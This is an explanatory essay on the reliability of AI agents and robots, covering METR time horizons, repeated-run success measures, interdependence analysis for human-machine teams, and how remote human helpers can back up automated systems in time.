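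To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the probability of success from the task's length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way.

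The 80 per cent horizon is much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file for the first three models below. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the 50 per cent horizon was at least 16 hours. The model's 80 per cent figure deserves less confidence because it comes from a second-hand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

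| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 3 hours | at least 5 |

The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours for the longer horizon and from 27 to 170 minutes for the shorter one. METR warns that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks. It added longer tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. When Metavert read the data file on 6 October 2026, the last update logged on METR's page was from 8 May.

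Few employers would accept a performer that fails at one task in five, so it would be useful to know the horizon at higher reliabilities. We can extend the curve to get an idea. If it is logistic in the logarithm of task length t, and h is the 50 per cent horizon, then

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that b is about 0.6. At that value the 95 per cent horizon would be about five minutes and the 99 per cent horizon about 20 seconds. These are illustrations and not measurements. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

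A model with a 50 per cent success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run only on the rest. On most of these tasks, then, it resembled the brittle robot, and a task's length was not enough to predict whether it would succeed.

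Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. The human completion times come from people who were new to the task, and an experienced employee who knows the project would often need less time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do what that employee does in a day.

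### Does an agent succeed every time?

Repeated runs show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. Researchers use pass@k, the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts at a task, and pass^k, the probability that it succeeds in all k. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), pass^k for a task equals the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k only if the attempts are independent.

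Suppose that each of the two robots tries to read every label ten times. The erratic robot gets all ten readings right (pass^k) for 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, of the labels, and at least one right (pass@k) for nearly all of them. The brittle robot scores 95 per cent on both measures when film covers 5 per cent of labels. A large gap between pass@k and pass^k is therefore a sign of random failure, not brittleness, and a brittle performer can score higher on pass^k than an erratic one. To detect brittleness, a tester has to vary the conditions as well as repeat the task.

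For many agents, there is a large gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated customer-service and office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average success rate of 66.5 per cent, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5 per cent of tasks. For Kimi-K3, the corresponding figures were 57.4 and 17.6 per cent.

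Still, 47.5 per cent is far higher than chance would produce if all the tasks were equally hard. An agent with an independent 66.5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would get 20 out of 20 on only about 0.03 per cent of tasks. Nearly half of the tasks must have been easy for Claude Opus 5, and it succeeded about 36 per cent of the time on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, was closer to the erratic robot. It always succeeded on 11 per cent of tasks, never succeeded on another 11 per cent, and had mixed results on the remaining 78 per cent.

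Retrying helps when an agent is erratic, provided that something can recognise the successful attempt, but it does little for systematic failures. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at analytical tasks, and for one class of decisions 11 of them never got a task right all three times. Agents that succeed occasionally could also produce that result. GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case of systematic failure. On another class of decisions, its pass^3 equalled its pass@3, which means it solved each task either in all three attempts or in none, so retrying did not increase the number of tasks it solved.

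Li and colleagues also varied the conditions by using tasks from five kinds of business. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 69 per cent of the time in retail but only 8 per cent of the time in car insurance. A company using that agent would see an average success rate of about 63 per cent if nine-tenths of its requests were retail and one-tenth car insurance, but 14 per cent if the proportions were reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol varied much less, with rates between 58 and 68 per cent in all five businesses. The customers were simulated, and one missing or wrong record made an attempt a failure, so the rates might differ in a real office.

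Even rewording a request can make an AI model perform worse. Rabanser and his colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA for general research tasks and τ-bench for customer service. Most models coped well when the researchers made software tools fail or changed the format of the data. But several did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded in ways a human assistant would hardly notice.

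### Successes that include human help

A success rate can also include tasks that people helped complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention in the preceding six months.

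OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. The figure does not show how many of those tasks would have failed without it, since some interventions may have made little difference. It also implies that nearly half succeeded with no intervention. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and nobody outside the company has checked the classifier's judgements. Even so, agents and researchers produced these successes together, much as the warehouse's record depended partly on the worker who read the wrapped labels, so they are weak evidence for how the agents would do alone.

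### Will better models remove the problem?

Rabanser and his colleagues argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that they may remain so because researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. They are responding to people who expect brittleness to disappear with better models, and they accept that a model that always succeeded would be consistent.

The trend supports the optimists' case. METR found that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown very similarly, and it expects the same at higher reliabilities. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year. At that rate, an 80 per cent horizon of 70 minutes would grow to about 12 hours in a year, though the post's author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Particular weaknesses can shrink even faster. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded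 on 8 per cent of the insurance attempts, and its successor, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 66 per cent.

But newer models are not always more reliable. In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 58 per cent while the older GPT-5.4 averaged 65 per cent, and the difference was larger in insurance. Rabanser and his colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate progress in customer service and almost no progress on general research tasks.

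That finding depends partly on how they defined reliability. Their overall score is higher when an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, which matters little to a user who only wants the right answer. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on it. This consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore becomes less consistent by this measure, which may help explain why smaller models often scored as well as larger ones or better. The brittle robot would score 1 and the erratic robot 0.81.

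The rising horizons show that agents can do longer tasks before their success rate falls below a given level, but not that it falls more gently beyond that point. The ratio between the two horizons was 6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the estimates are too uncertain to show a clear change. The horizons are also measured on a fixed set of tasks, while users change what they ask for. OpenAI's researchers gave their agents longer and higher-level tasks over the year. If users respond to every improvement this way, agents will keep working near their limits even as those limits rise.

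An imperfect agent could stop being brittle if it recognised the tasks on which it is likely to fail and passed them to somebody else in time. The evidence on this ability is mixed. Rabanser and his colleagues found that recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence is closer to their average success. Discrimination, which would show a partner which results to check, generally improved in customer service. On the general research tasks it barely improved, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

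## How can designers find the tasks that need a partner?

The worker who read the wrapped labels was supporting the robot, but nobody had planned that support. To plan for it, designers need to know which parts of a job a partner could help with and which depend on a single performer. They can find out through interdependence analysis, in which they fill in a table showing who could do each part of the job and who could help. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues set out this method in 2014 as a key part of Coactive Design.

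The table is part of a longer design cycle, which *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) summarises. Designers first use the table to identify ways partners could depend on each other, which is the most complex part of the cycle. They then select some of these, build what those dependencies require, and evaluate the result using users' feedback and measured performance.

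### Filling in the table

The designer starts by breaking the job into tasks, the tasks into subtasks, and the subtasks into capacities, which are the knowledge, skills and abilities each subtask requires. "Fetch a parcel" is too coarse to rate as a whole, because a robot that navigates well but grips badly would get one middling rating that wouldn't show where it needs help. Analysts identify the capacities with cognitive task analysis, a family of techniques for working out what people notice, know and decide as they work.

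For each capacity, the designer then names a performer and one or more supporting partners, and gives each a colour. The colours mean different things for performers and for supporting partners.

| Colour | Performer | Supporting partner |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Help would improve efficiency |
| Yellow | Can do it, but less than fully reliably | Help would improve reliability |
| Orange | Can do part of it, but not enough | The performer needs the help |
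| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Yellow in the partner's column means that the partner's help would make the performer more reliable, not that the partner is unreliable. Green means only that help would save time or effort, so it is not the best rating for a partner.

Next, the designer swaps the roles and rates everyone again, because helping and performing require different abilities. In *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) point out that a person may be too weak to carry a heavy object alone but strong enough to help someone else carry it.

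For the warehouse robot and the worker, a table cut down to five capacities might look like this:

| Capacity | Robot performs | Worker supports | Worker performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the parcel's shelf | Green | Red | Red | Red |
| Choose a route | Green | Green | Green | Red |
| Read the label | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Grip the box | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
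| Carry a three-metre carton | Orange | Orange | Orange | Orange |

Only the robot has a connection to the stock list, and it has no screen to show anyone what it finds. Either the robot or the worker can choose a route, and the worker can save the robot time by telling it which aisles are blocked. The robot misreads labels under plastic film, and the worker sometimes confuses long numbers when she is tired. The boxes are on high shelves, where she can't reach them or see how the robot is holding them. Carrying the long carton takes both of them, one at each end.

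These ratings describe the current warehouse, and a different design would change some of the reds. If the robot had a camera on its gripper and a stop button, the worker could notice a bad grip and stop the robot before the box fell, and her rating as a partner would change from red to yellow. The designer can fill in a second set of ratings for a warehouse she might build. For each kind of help she wants, she notes what each partner would need to see, anticipate and influence what the other does.

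### Reading the combinations

The designer reads the performer's and partner's colours together. Gripping is the most worrying row, because the robot is yellow and the worker red. The robot sometimes drops a box and nobody can prevent it or put it right, so the robot is both brittle and a critical point of failure. Johnson and his colleagues linked yellow performers to brittleness, in 2014 and in a later paper for NATO, and warned against letting any team member become a critical point of failure.

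The erratic robot and the brittle one would both be yellow, because both were right 95 per cent of the time, so yellow alone doesn't show that a robot is brittle. The designer still has to find out which kind of failure she is dealing with before she chooses a remedy.

For label reading, both the robot and the worker are yellow. The robot could do the job alone, so help is optional but valuable. The table leaves out coverage, so it doesn't show how valuable the help is. A partner whose help would improve reliability is yellow whether they would catch nearly every error or one in ten.

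Looking up the shelf is coded green with red because the robot does it reliably but nobody can help. A designer looking only for poor performance would skip this row, yet if the robot loses its connection, nobody can find the parcel. Treating green with red as a single point of failure is an inference from the term's definition. Nagy and Miller (2021) explain in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* that analysts can use the colours to find single points of failure, but they don't say which combination marks one.

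A red rating for the partner also doesn't prove that a task depends on one performer, because a partner who can't help may still be able to take over. The designer has to check the ratings with the roles swapped as well. In this row the worker is also red as the performer, so only the robot can find the shelf. If the manager printed the stock list every morning, the worker could look up the shelf herself, though less reliably as the list went out of date. Her rating as a performer would change to yellow, and the task could still be done if the connection were lost.

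Green with green, as in choosing a route, is the least urgent combination. The robot can manage alone, and help only makes it faster.

#### When the performer must have help

Carrying the carton is different because neither partner can do it alone. This is what Johnson and his colleagues called required interdependence, where the performer can't finish without the partner. They distinguished it from opportunistic interdependence, where the performer could finish alone but would do better with help. The help with routes and labels is opportunistic interdependence, which the group called soft interdependence in a 2011 paper.

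An opportunistic partner can make up for a performer's failure, but a required partner adds another way for the task to fail. If the robot and the worker each do their part correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, they deliver the carton only about 90 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The task therefore has two single points of failure, the robot and the worker. A third helper who could take over either end of the carton would remove both.

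An orange performer with a red partner would mean that the performer can do part of the work and nobody can supply the rest. Unless swapping the roles offers another way, the team can't do the job, and the designer has to add a capability or drop the task. If a performer is red, the designer looks for a different performer.

#### Tracing the workflows

A workflow is one way to do the whole job, specifying at each row who performs and whether the other helps. In the warehouse, there is one way to look up the shelf and three ways to choose a route (the robot alone, the robot with the worker's help, or the worker alone). There are four ways to read the label, one way to grip the box, and two ways to carry the carton, depending on who leads. Multiplying these gives 24 workflows, of which function allocation would have kept one.

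All 24 workflows need the robot to look up the shelf and grip the box, so the high total doesn't protect against a failure at either step. Adding a fifth way to read the label would raise the total to 30 without changing that. The designer should therefore look for rows that every workflow passes through in the same way, since these correspond to the one-event cut sets of a fault tree.

Some planned workflows also can't be carried out in practice. If the worker reads the label, she must be able to tell the robot what it says. Otherwise, the robot may keep using its own misreading even though she knows the right address.

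### Who sees the other aircraft?

The NATO paper applied the analysis to collision avoidance in aircraft, where neither the automation nor the pilot is fully reliable. The automation detects other aircraft through their transponders, which are radios that reply with information such as altitude. It therefore misses aircraft that don't have a transponder. Pilots can see those aircraft through the window, but they sometimes miss traffic because they aren't paying attention.

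For the capacity "notice other aircraft", the pilot and the automation are both yellow as performers. Each is also yellow as a partner, because each can notice some aircraft that the other misses. The pilot may spot a glider that has no transponder, and the automation can warn a pilot who is looking at a chart.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 aircraft pass nearby and 100 of them have no transponder. The automation notices only the 900 with transponders, and the pilot misses 300 of the 1,000. If he is just as likely to miss an aircraft with a transponder as one without, he misses 30 of the 100 that the automation can't detect. Together they notice 970 aircraft, compared with 900 for the automation alone and 700 for the pilot alone.

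| Who looks for traffic | Aircraft missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 300 |
| Automation alone | 100 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 30 |
| Both, if the pilot misses half of those without transponders | 50 |

Designers using function allocation would give the task to the automation, since it misses only a third as many aircraft as the pilot. They would then lose a partner who could have noticed 70 of the 100 aircraft the automation missed. The pilot performs worse overall but is still a useful partner because he misses different aircraft.

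The last row covers the case where aircraft without transponders are harder to see, perhaps because many of them are small. The pilot then more often misses the same aircraft as the automation, so his help is worth less. The colours are the same in both cases.

The ratings change with the weather. In thick cloud the pilot can't see any traffic, so his rating as a partner drops to red while the automation stays yellow, and the pair misses all 100 aircraft without transponders. A designer who filled in the table only for clear skies would conclude that the two partners support each other, and would overlook that the pilot can't do so in thick cloud. She needs separate ratings for each set of conditions in which either partner's abilities differ.

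Noticing an aircraft is the first capacity. Somebody must then judge whether it is on a collision course, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. If the pilot sees a glider that the automation has missed, the automation may still recommend a turn towards it. His sighting helps only if he can override the recommendation, so the designer also has to check the remaining rows for the case where only the pilot has seen the glider.

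### How does this differ from failure analysis?

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers also go through a system in a table, but they start from what could go wrong. For label reading, an engineer might write that film causes a misreading, that the robot then picks the wrong parcel, and that a customer receives somebody else's medicine. Engineers commonly score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Interdependence analysis doesn't include these scores, so a misread label is yellow whatever the parcel contains. However, failure mode and effects analysis doesn't require the engineer to ask who else could read the label.

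Larwood and colleagues apply failure analysis to the points where a person and an AI system exchange information. They draw a diagram of what the person and the system each do, mark every exchange, list the ways it could fail, and trace each failure's causes and consequences. Their example is an imaginary system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. They were inspired by an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance for an aircraft with a fuel emergency to land sooner.

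In an interdependence analysis, the controller and the AI would probably both be yellow, and the AI would look like a worthwhile partner. A partner's yellow rating depends on its help working, and Larwood and his colleagues consider how that help could fail. The recommended order might keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. After several such experiences, the controller might ignore the system altogether, even when it was right, or follow its advice without understanding it.

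Nagy and Miller combined the two approaches for weapons that use machine learning. The US Navy's safety reviewers require a detailed check of the code behind any function they class as critical. Such checks are impractical for machine learning, because the behaviour comes from training data and complex mathematics that inspectors can't easily follow. A function counts as less critical if a person can intervene, so Nagy and Miller used interdependence analysis to look for places where this was possible.

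Their test case was an unarmed system in which a truck carries two robots to a delivery zone, where they find their way to the recipients and hand over packages. The table covers 15 capacities, including recognising the customer by computer vision. A user can check on a screen whom the robot has identified and cancel the delivery. Nagy and Miller add that such a check may not be feasible in other systems, whose reviewers might have to accept the risk.

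For the rows that involve machine learning, Nagy and Miller also asked whether the algorithm could give a faulty result, whether people and the machine could misunderstand or mislead each other, and whether an attacker could interfere. One algorithm chooses which information to use in planning a route. The user can inspect its statistics, change its inputs and run it again, which helps with all three problems. But the same access lets the user introduce errors, and they rely on training to address that risk. They recommend adding a column to the table for suspected causes of failure.

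Nagy and Miller's argument has a weakness that the 737 MAX exposed. Boeing also gave a function a less severe hazard rating because it expected pilots to correct it, and on two of the three flights where they needed to, they could not. Nagy and Miller recognise part of the problem when they write that a user's final approval is meaningless if the user doesn't know enough to judge how well the algorithm is coping. A screen and a cancel button show only that a person could step in. Reviewers would still need evidence that people do so correctly and in time before treating the function as less critical.

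### Who has used the method?

Several projects have used interdependence analysis to decide what a future machine should be able to do. In *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Immediate Actions* (2017), Marine Corps captains Wilcox and Chenoweth applied it to a four-person fire team working with robots. They chose the moment when the team meets an enemy, because it is dangerous and leaves little time to think. They used Marine Corps doctrine to build a decision tree covering ambushes, chance encounters and sightings of an enemy. They then filled in tables for the decisions and for actions such as returning fire, breaking contact and finding cover.

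Their results included areas where current robots could already be useful and others where the robots needed more development. They give the example of a person who plans routes better and a machine that has better information about the surroundings. If the machine shares that information, the person can plan a better route for the whole team. Comparing the two only as route planners would have hidden what the machine could contribute.

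A 2022 student project by Drake and others combined the method with computer models and simulation experiments. The students studied a reconnaissance and strike mission involving a crewed vertical-takeoff aircraft, a drone launched from it, and a ground control station. They produced system requirements, an architecture and a conceptual design. With three parties, a performer can have more than one possible partner, so the designer has more columns to fill in.

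These projects show that people outside the original group can use the method, though the users are less varied than the list suggests. Nagy and Miller's paper, the Marine thesis and the drone project all have links to the US Naval Postgraduate School, and Miller co-supervised the thesis. The projects mainly produced requirements and designs, which don't show whether the resulting machines would work better than machines designed another way.

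More recent work tends to use the ideas without necessarily filling in a new table. The 2026 humanoid-robot thesis uses Coactive Design to justify the screens on which expert operators write and supervise the robot's behaviour, and relies on an interdependence analysis from earlier work. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) applies the same principles to AI agents that work with several people over long periods. It addresses the problem that an agent's notes and files can outlast the conversations that gave them meaning, so a colleague may pick up a plan weeks later without knowing that the reason for it no longer applies.

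A table of abilities can't easily show that a partner's ability to help may decline without anyone changing the system. A colleague may be well able to correct the agent's plan on Monday, and so be rated yellow as a partner. A month later she may have the same skills and access but no longer understand what the plan was for.

### Objections

Nagy and Miller concede that the ratings are subjective, but reply that choosing a colour forces the analyst to think carefully about how the person and the algorithm interact. That is a good reason to use the table to prompt questions, but a weaker reason to treat the colours as evidence, since an analyst can think carefully and still be wrong. Had Boeing's engineers filled in a table from their own assumptions, they would have rated the pilots as capable partners for MCAS, and the row would have looked safe. The colours alone would not have drawn attention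 to the fact that the manual didn't mention MCAS, though asking what the pilots needed to see might have.

Analysts must also judge where one colour ends and the next begins. Nearly every person and machine is, strictly speaking, "less than fully reliable", so an analyst must decide how rare failures have to be for a green rating. Yellow covers a wide range of cases too. Nagy and Miller observe that a 90 per cent success rate may be acceptable for recommending shoes but not for telling a missile launcher from a church steeple, yet both algorithms would be yellow. Where success rates are known, designers can write them beside the colours and calculate how much a partner would add.

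A second objection is that the analysis takes time. The Marine captains needed about a dozen tables for a fire team's reaction to enemy contact, a small part of what such a team does. They argue that the effort is justified because it shows developers early where to spend time and money. Nagy and Miller similarly argue that the analysis can quickly reveal where some designers have given users no way to see or influence an algorithm, though the developer may then have to redo the work. Neither project measured how much time the analysis saved.

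Analysts can shorten the work by leaving out parts of the analysis, but they lose information. Nagy and Miller simplified their table by rating only the arrangement in which the robot makes the delivery. Without ratings for the swapped roles, however, a designer can't tell whether somebody could take over a task that nobody can help the robot with.

The method also requires expertise in both the job and the machine. Wilcox and Chenoweth knew the job and had written doctrine to work from. In one row of Nagy and Miller's table, an algorithm estimates missing information in a way that users can't follow. They argue that its results are provably useful, but that reviewers must understand the proof and how to apply it. A single analyst may not know enough about both the job and the machine to choose the colours. When Centeio Jorge and her colleagues tried out their own version of the table, their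 findings suggested that guided conversations could improve the design process.

#### Able to help, but willing?

Centeio Jorge and her colleagues object that the 2014 paper's ratings cover only ability. A partner who can help may not want to, or may not be allowed to. For each task and role, they therefore also rate willingness and external factors, including workload, surroundings and permission. Someone might prefer to carry a light object alone but welcome a robot's help with a heavy one. A machine might be able to decide whose life to save in a disaster but not be permitted to, because its designers want a person to make that decision.

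Johnson and Bradshaw had already added trust to the table in 2021, but according to Centeio Jorge and her colleagues, their extension covered only trust in the performer. Trust in the partner matters too, because help that the performer rejects can't improve anything. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) notes that workers may welcome an AI system's monitoring as support or reject the same behaviour as supervision. If designers rated only ability, they would colour the system yellow in both cases.

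The evidence for the extended table is still thin. Its developers tested it on a search-and-rescue scenario, in two interviews with two people each and a discussion with five experts. They concluded that it had potential to help with decisions and with communication within a team. Feedback from nine people is useful for improving the table but is not evidence that teams planned with it perform better. The extra ratings also make the table longer, which adds to the objection about time.

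#### Can interdependence be measured?

The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) criticises research in this area for relying on fixed boundaries between tasks and for lacking a mathematical foundation for interdependence. The collision-avoidance example shows why fixed ratings are a problem, since the pilot's colour rating changed when the aircraft flew into cloud. Designers can make a separate table for each set of conditions, but they can only cover conditions they have thought of, as with Woods's brittle systems.

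The method lacks mathematics partly because it is meant for designers to fill in the colours before anybody has built or tested the machine, when there are no failure rates to put into a formula. Once the team exists, researchers can observe how much its members depend on each other. *Who Is Helping Whom?*, published in 2026, does this for teams of people and AI agents that play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The paper describes each action by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. If one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up to cook, the second action depends on the first. Researchers can count these links to measure how much the players rely on each other, without asking anyone for an opinion.

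The researchers paired leading agents with human participants and with computer models of human players. Earlier work had described such agents as cooperative because their teams earned high scores. But the agents often failed to bring about cooperation, and interdependence was low across the teams. A high score was therefore not a reliable sign of cooperation, since two cooks can each prepare whole dishes alone and still score well.

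The finding should make users of the colour table cautious about opportunistic help. A yellow or green for a partner means that the partner could help, but a team can succeed for a long time without that help. Measurement would show which of the planned links the team uses. Measurement is harder outside a game, because a researcher would have to describe every relevant action and its effects formally. It would also miss some support that matters for reliability, such as a pilot watching the traffic and correctly leaving the automation alone. He has changed nothing, so a count of linked actions may show no interdependence even if he was ready to step in throughout the flight.

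## What must be built so that a partner can help in time?

A pilot can back up a collision-avoidance system only because the cockpit has a window, a display of what the automation is about to do, and controls that override it. The colour table records who could help the performer, but the designers still have to build a way for them to do so.

In 2014, Johnson and his colleagues divided these means into observability, predictability and directability. Observability is being able to see what a partner is doing and how the task is going. Predictability is being able to anticipate what the partner will do well enough to plan around it. Directability is being able to influence what the partner does through a command, a suggestion or a warning. Each depends on both partners. A robot's display of its plans helps only if the person can interpret it, and a person's order works only if the robot can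 accept it.

*Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, a short restatement of the approach, finds the same three needs in a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen of a science team working with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to understand what had gone wrong. They also didn't know why it had made certain decisions, and they had no authority over actions that only the robot could perform. The paper warns that putting a human "in-the-loop", as this system did, does not guarantee effective teamwork.

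### Fong's rover

Johnson and his colleagues derived the three requirements using a rover developed by the roboticist Terrence Fong. The rover drives by itself until it detects an obstacle and cannot determine whether it can pass. It then shows a person an image of the obstacle, asks whether it can pass, and acts on the answer.

Suppose the obstacle is a clump of tall grass, which the rover's sensors can't distinguish from a rock. The person could tell the difference at a glance, but she is in another room and busy with something else. To provide observability, the rover must detect its own uncertainty and send her a question, so that she knows it needs help. It must also send an image of the obstacle, because the words "obstacle ahead" would leave her guessing.

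The partner's answer is useless unless the rover can act on it. If the navigation software treats every detected object as a wall, the rover can't act on a "yes" until the designers change the software to provide directability. The partnership also needs predictability in both directions. She needs to know what a "yes" will make the rover do, and the designers need to know roughly how long she takes to reply and what the rover should do if she doesn't.

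| What is missing | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Observability | She doesn't know that the rover has stopped, or can't see why |
| Predictability | She says yes, expecting it to creep forward, and it drives on at full speed |
| Directability | She can see that it is only grass, but the rover can't use her answer |

The requirements therefore affect the robot's programming as well as the person's screen. Designers who finish the navigation software first and add the screen afterwards may find that the screen has nothing to control.

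The rover also notifies its partner rather than relying on the partner to keep watching. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, illustrates this choice with a worker who needs to know when a teammate has finished with a hammer. She can keep watching, but this takes up her attention and creates a single point of failure, since nobody else will tell her if she looks away. If the teammate notifies her instead, it takes some effort from both but leaves her free to work.

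Notification works only for problems the machine detects. If the rover classifies a rock as grass with high confidence, it will drive into the rock without alerting its partner, so the partner still needs a way to notice problems the rover hasn't reported.

### A script the operator could correct

The IHMC team learned how much directability matters when it prepared a simulated humanoid robot for a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. For one task, grasping a hose, the team wrote a script, a stored sequence of movements for the robot to play back.

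At first, the operator started the script and the robot played it blindly to the end. This failed because a script contains assumptions about where the hose is and how the robot is standing, and during blind playback nobody can discover a wrong assumption before the robot acts on it.

The team then let the operator play the script one step at a time. He could check the result of each movement and knew which one came next, so the robot's behaviour became observable and fairly predictable. But if the hand was in the wrong place, he could only decline to continue, because the script still gave him no way to correct it.

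The final version made the script directable, because he could also edit, replay or skip a step. If the hand stopped short of the hose, for example, he could change its target position and repeat the movement.

The team reported results from five runs of about ten scripts each. About half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight.

If any failed script would have ended the run without recovery, and failures are independent, a success rate of 42 in 50 gives a chance of 0.84¹⁰, or about 17 per cent, of completing ten scripts in a row. The robot alone might have done worse, because some of the operator's interventions may have prevented failures. Others may have been unnecessary, and the figures don't separate the two.

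Eight recoveries out of eight is a coverage of 100 per cent, but the sample is small. If the true coverage were only 69 per cent, the operator would still recover all eight times in about one set of eight in 20. The team was also operating its own robot, and someone unfamiliar with the system might not have known which step to edit. The redesign shows most clearly that an operator needs different controls for seeing an error and for correcting it.

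### How long does the partner have?

Help is useful only if it arrives before the error becomes irreversible. A designer can check this by adding up the delays:

time to notice + time to reach the partner + time to decide + time to act < time until the error can't be undone

With the same skill and equipment, the worker can be a good backup for one of the warehouse robot's failures and almost no help with another, because they leave her different amounts of time to act. If a box falls one second after the robot's grip starts to slip, she will probably press the stop button too late, even with a camera picture. If the robot misreads a label, she can correct the mistake at any time before the van leaves.

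Driverless taxis show how little time a partner can have to help. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay between the company's cars and its remote assistance staff at about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres a second. At these median delays, it covers about four metres while an image goes out and a reply comes back if the agent is in the United States, and about seven if the agent is abroad. If the agent takes two seconds to decide, the car covers another 28 metres.

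A remote agent is a poor backup for emergency braking. Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that Waymo's agents advise the car's software and do not directly control the vehicle. Axios also found from robotaxi companies' replies to a senator that delays varied by company and that each company seemed to decide for itself how much delay was dangerous.

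Designers can give the partner more time by letting the machine wait. The hose script paused after every step so the operator could think. Fong's rover could wait in front of its obstacle. But waiting is safe only in some places. A car that waits in the middle of a junction creates a new problem for everyone else.

### One operator for 20 vehicles

A partner who serves many machines may be busy when one of them needs her. Suppose one operator supports 20 delivery vehicles. Each sends her one request an hour on average, and each request takes her two minutes. That is 40 minutes of work an hour, so she is busy 67 per cent of the time. If m operators receive λ requests an hour and each request takes s hours, then

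share of time busy = ρ = λ × s / m

Vehicles sometimes have to wait even though a third of her time is free, because requests arrive irregularly. If they arrive at random and independently, and one operator spends the same time on each, queueing theory gives

average wait = s × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

| Requests per hour | Operator busy | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
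| 24 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 29 minutes |
| 60 | All the time | Grows without limit |

Raising the load from 20 requests an hour to 24 adds two minutes to the average wait, but raising it from 27 to 29 adds 20 minutes. An operator who is busy 90 per cent of the time has almost no capacity left for a surprise, though a manager may think she is well used.

If requests triple to 60 an hour, each hour brings 120 minutes of work. She answers 30 and another 30 join the queue, so the backlog grows for as long as the surge lasts. If the surge ends after an hour, she can clear only ten old requests an hour on top of the 20 new ones, so the queue takes three more hours to clear.

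The backlog can't keep growing, because a vehicle that is waiting doesn't send new requests. With 20 vehicles, it would level off when about ten were waiting, because the ten still moving would send 30 requests an hour, the most she can answer. Each vehicle would then alternate between driving for 20 minutes and waiting for about 20, including the time she spends on its request.

The formula for the average wait assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another. A snowstorm or a power cut can make them all need help at once, which uses up the help available. This is a form of common-cause failure, and an operator shared by a whole fleet can therefore be a single point of failure.

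### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

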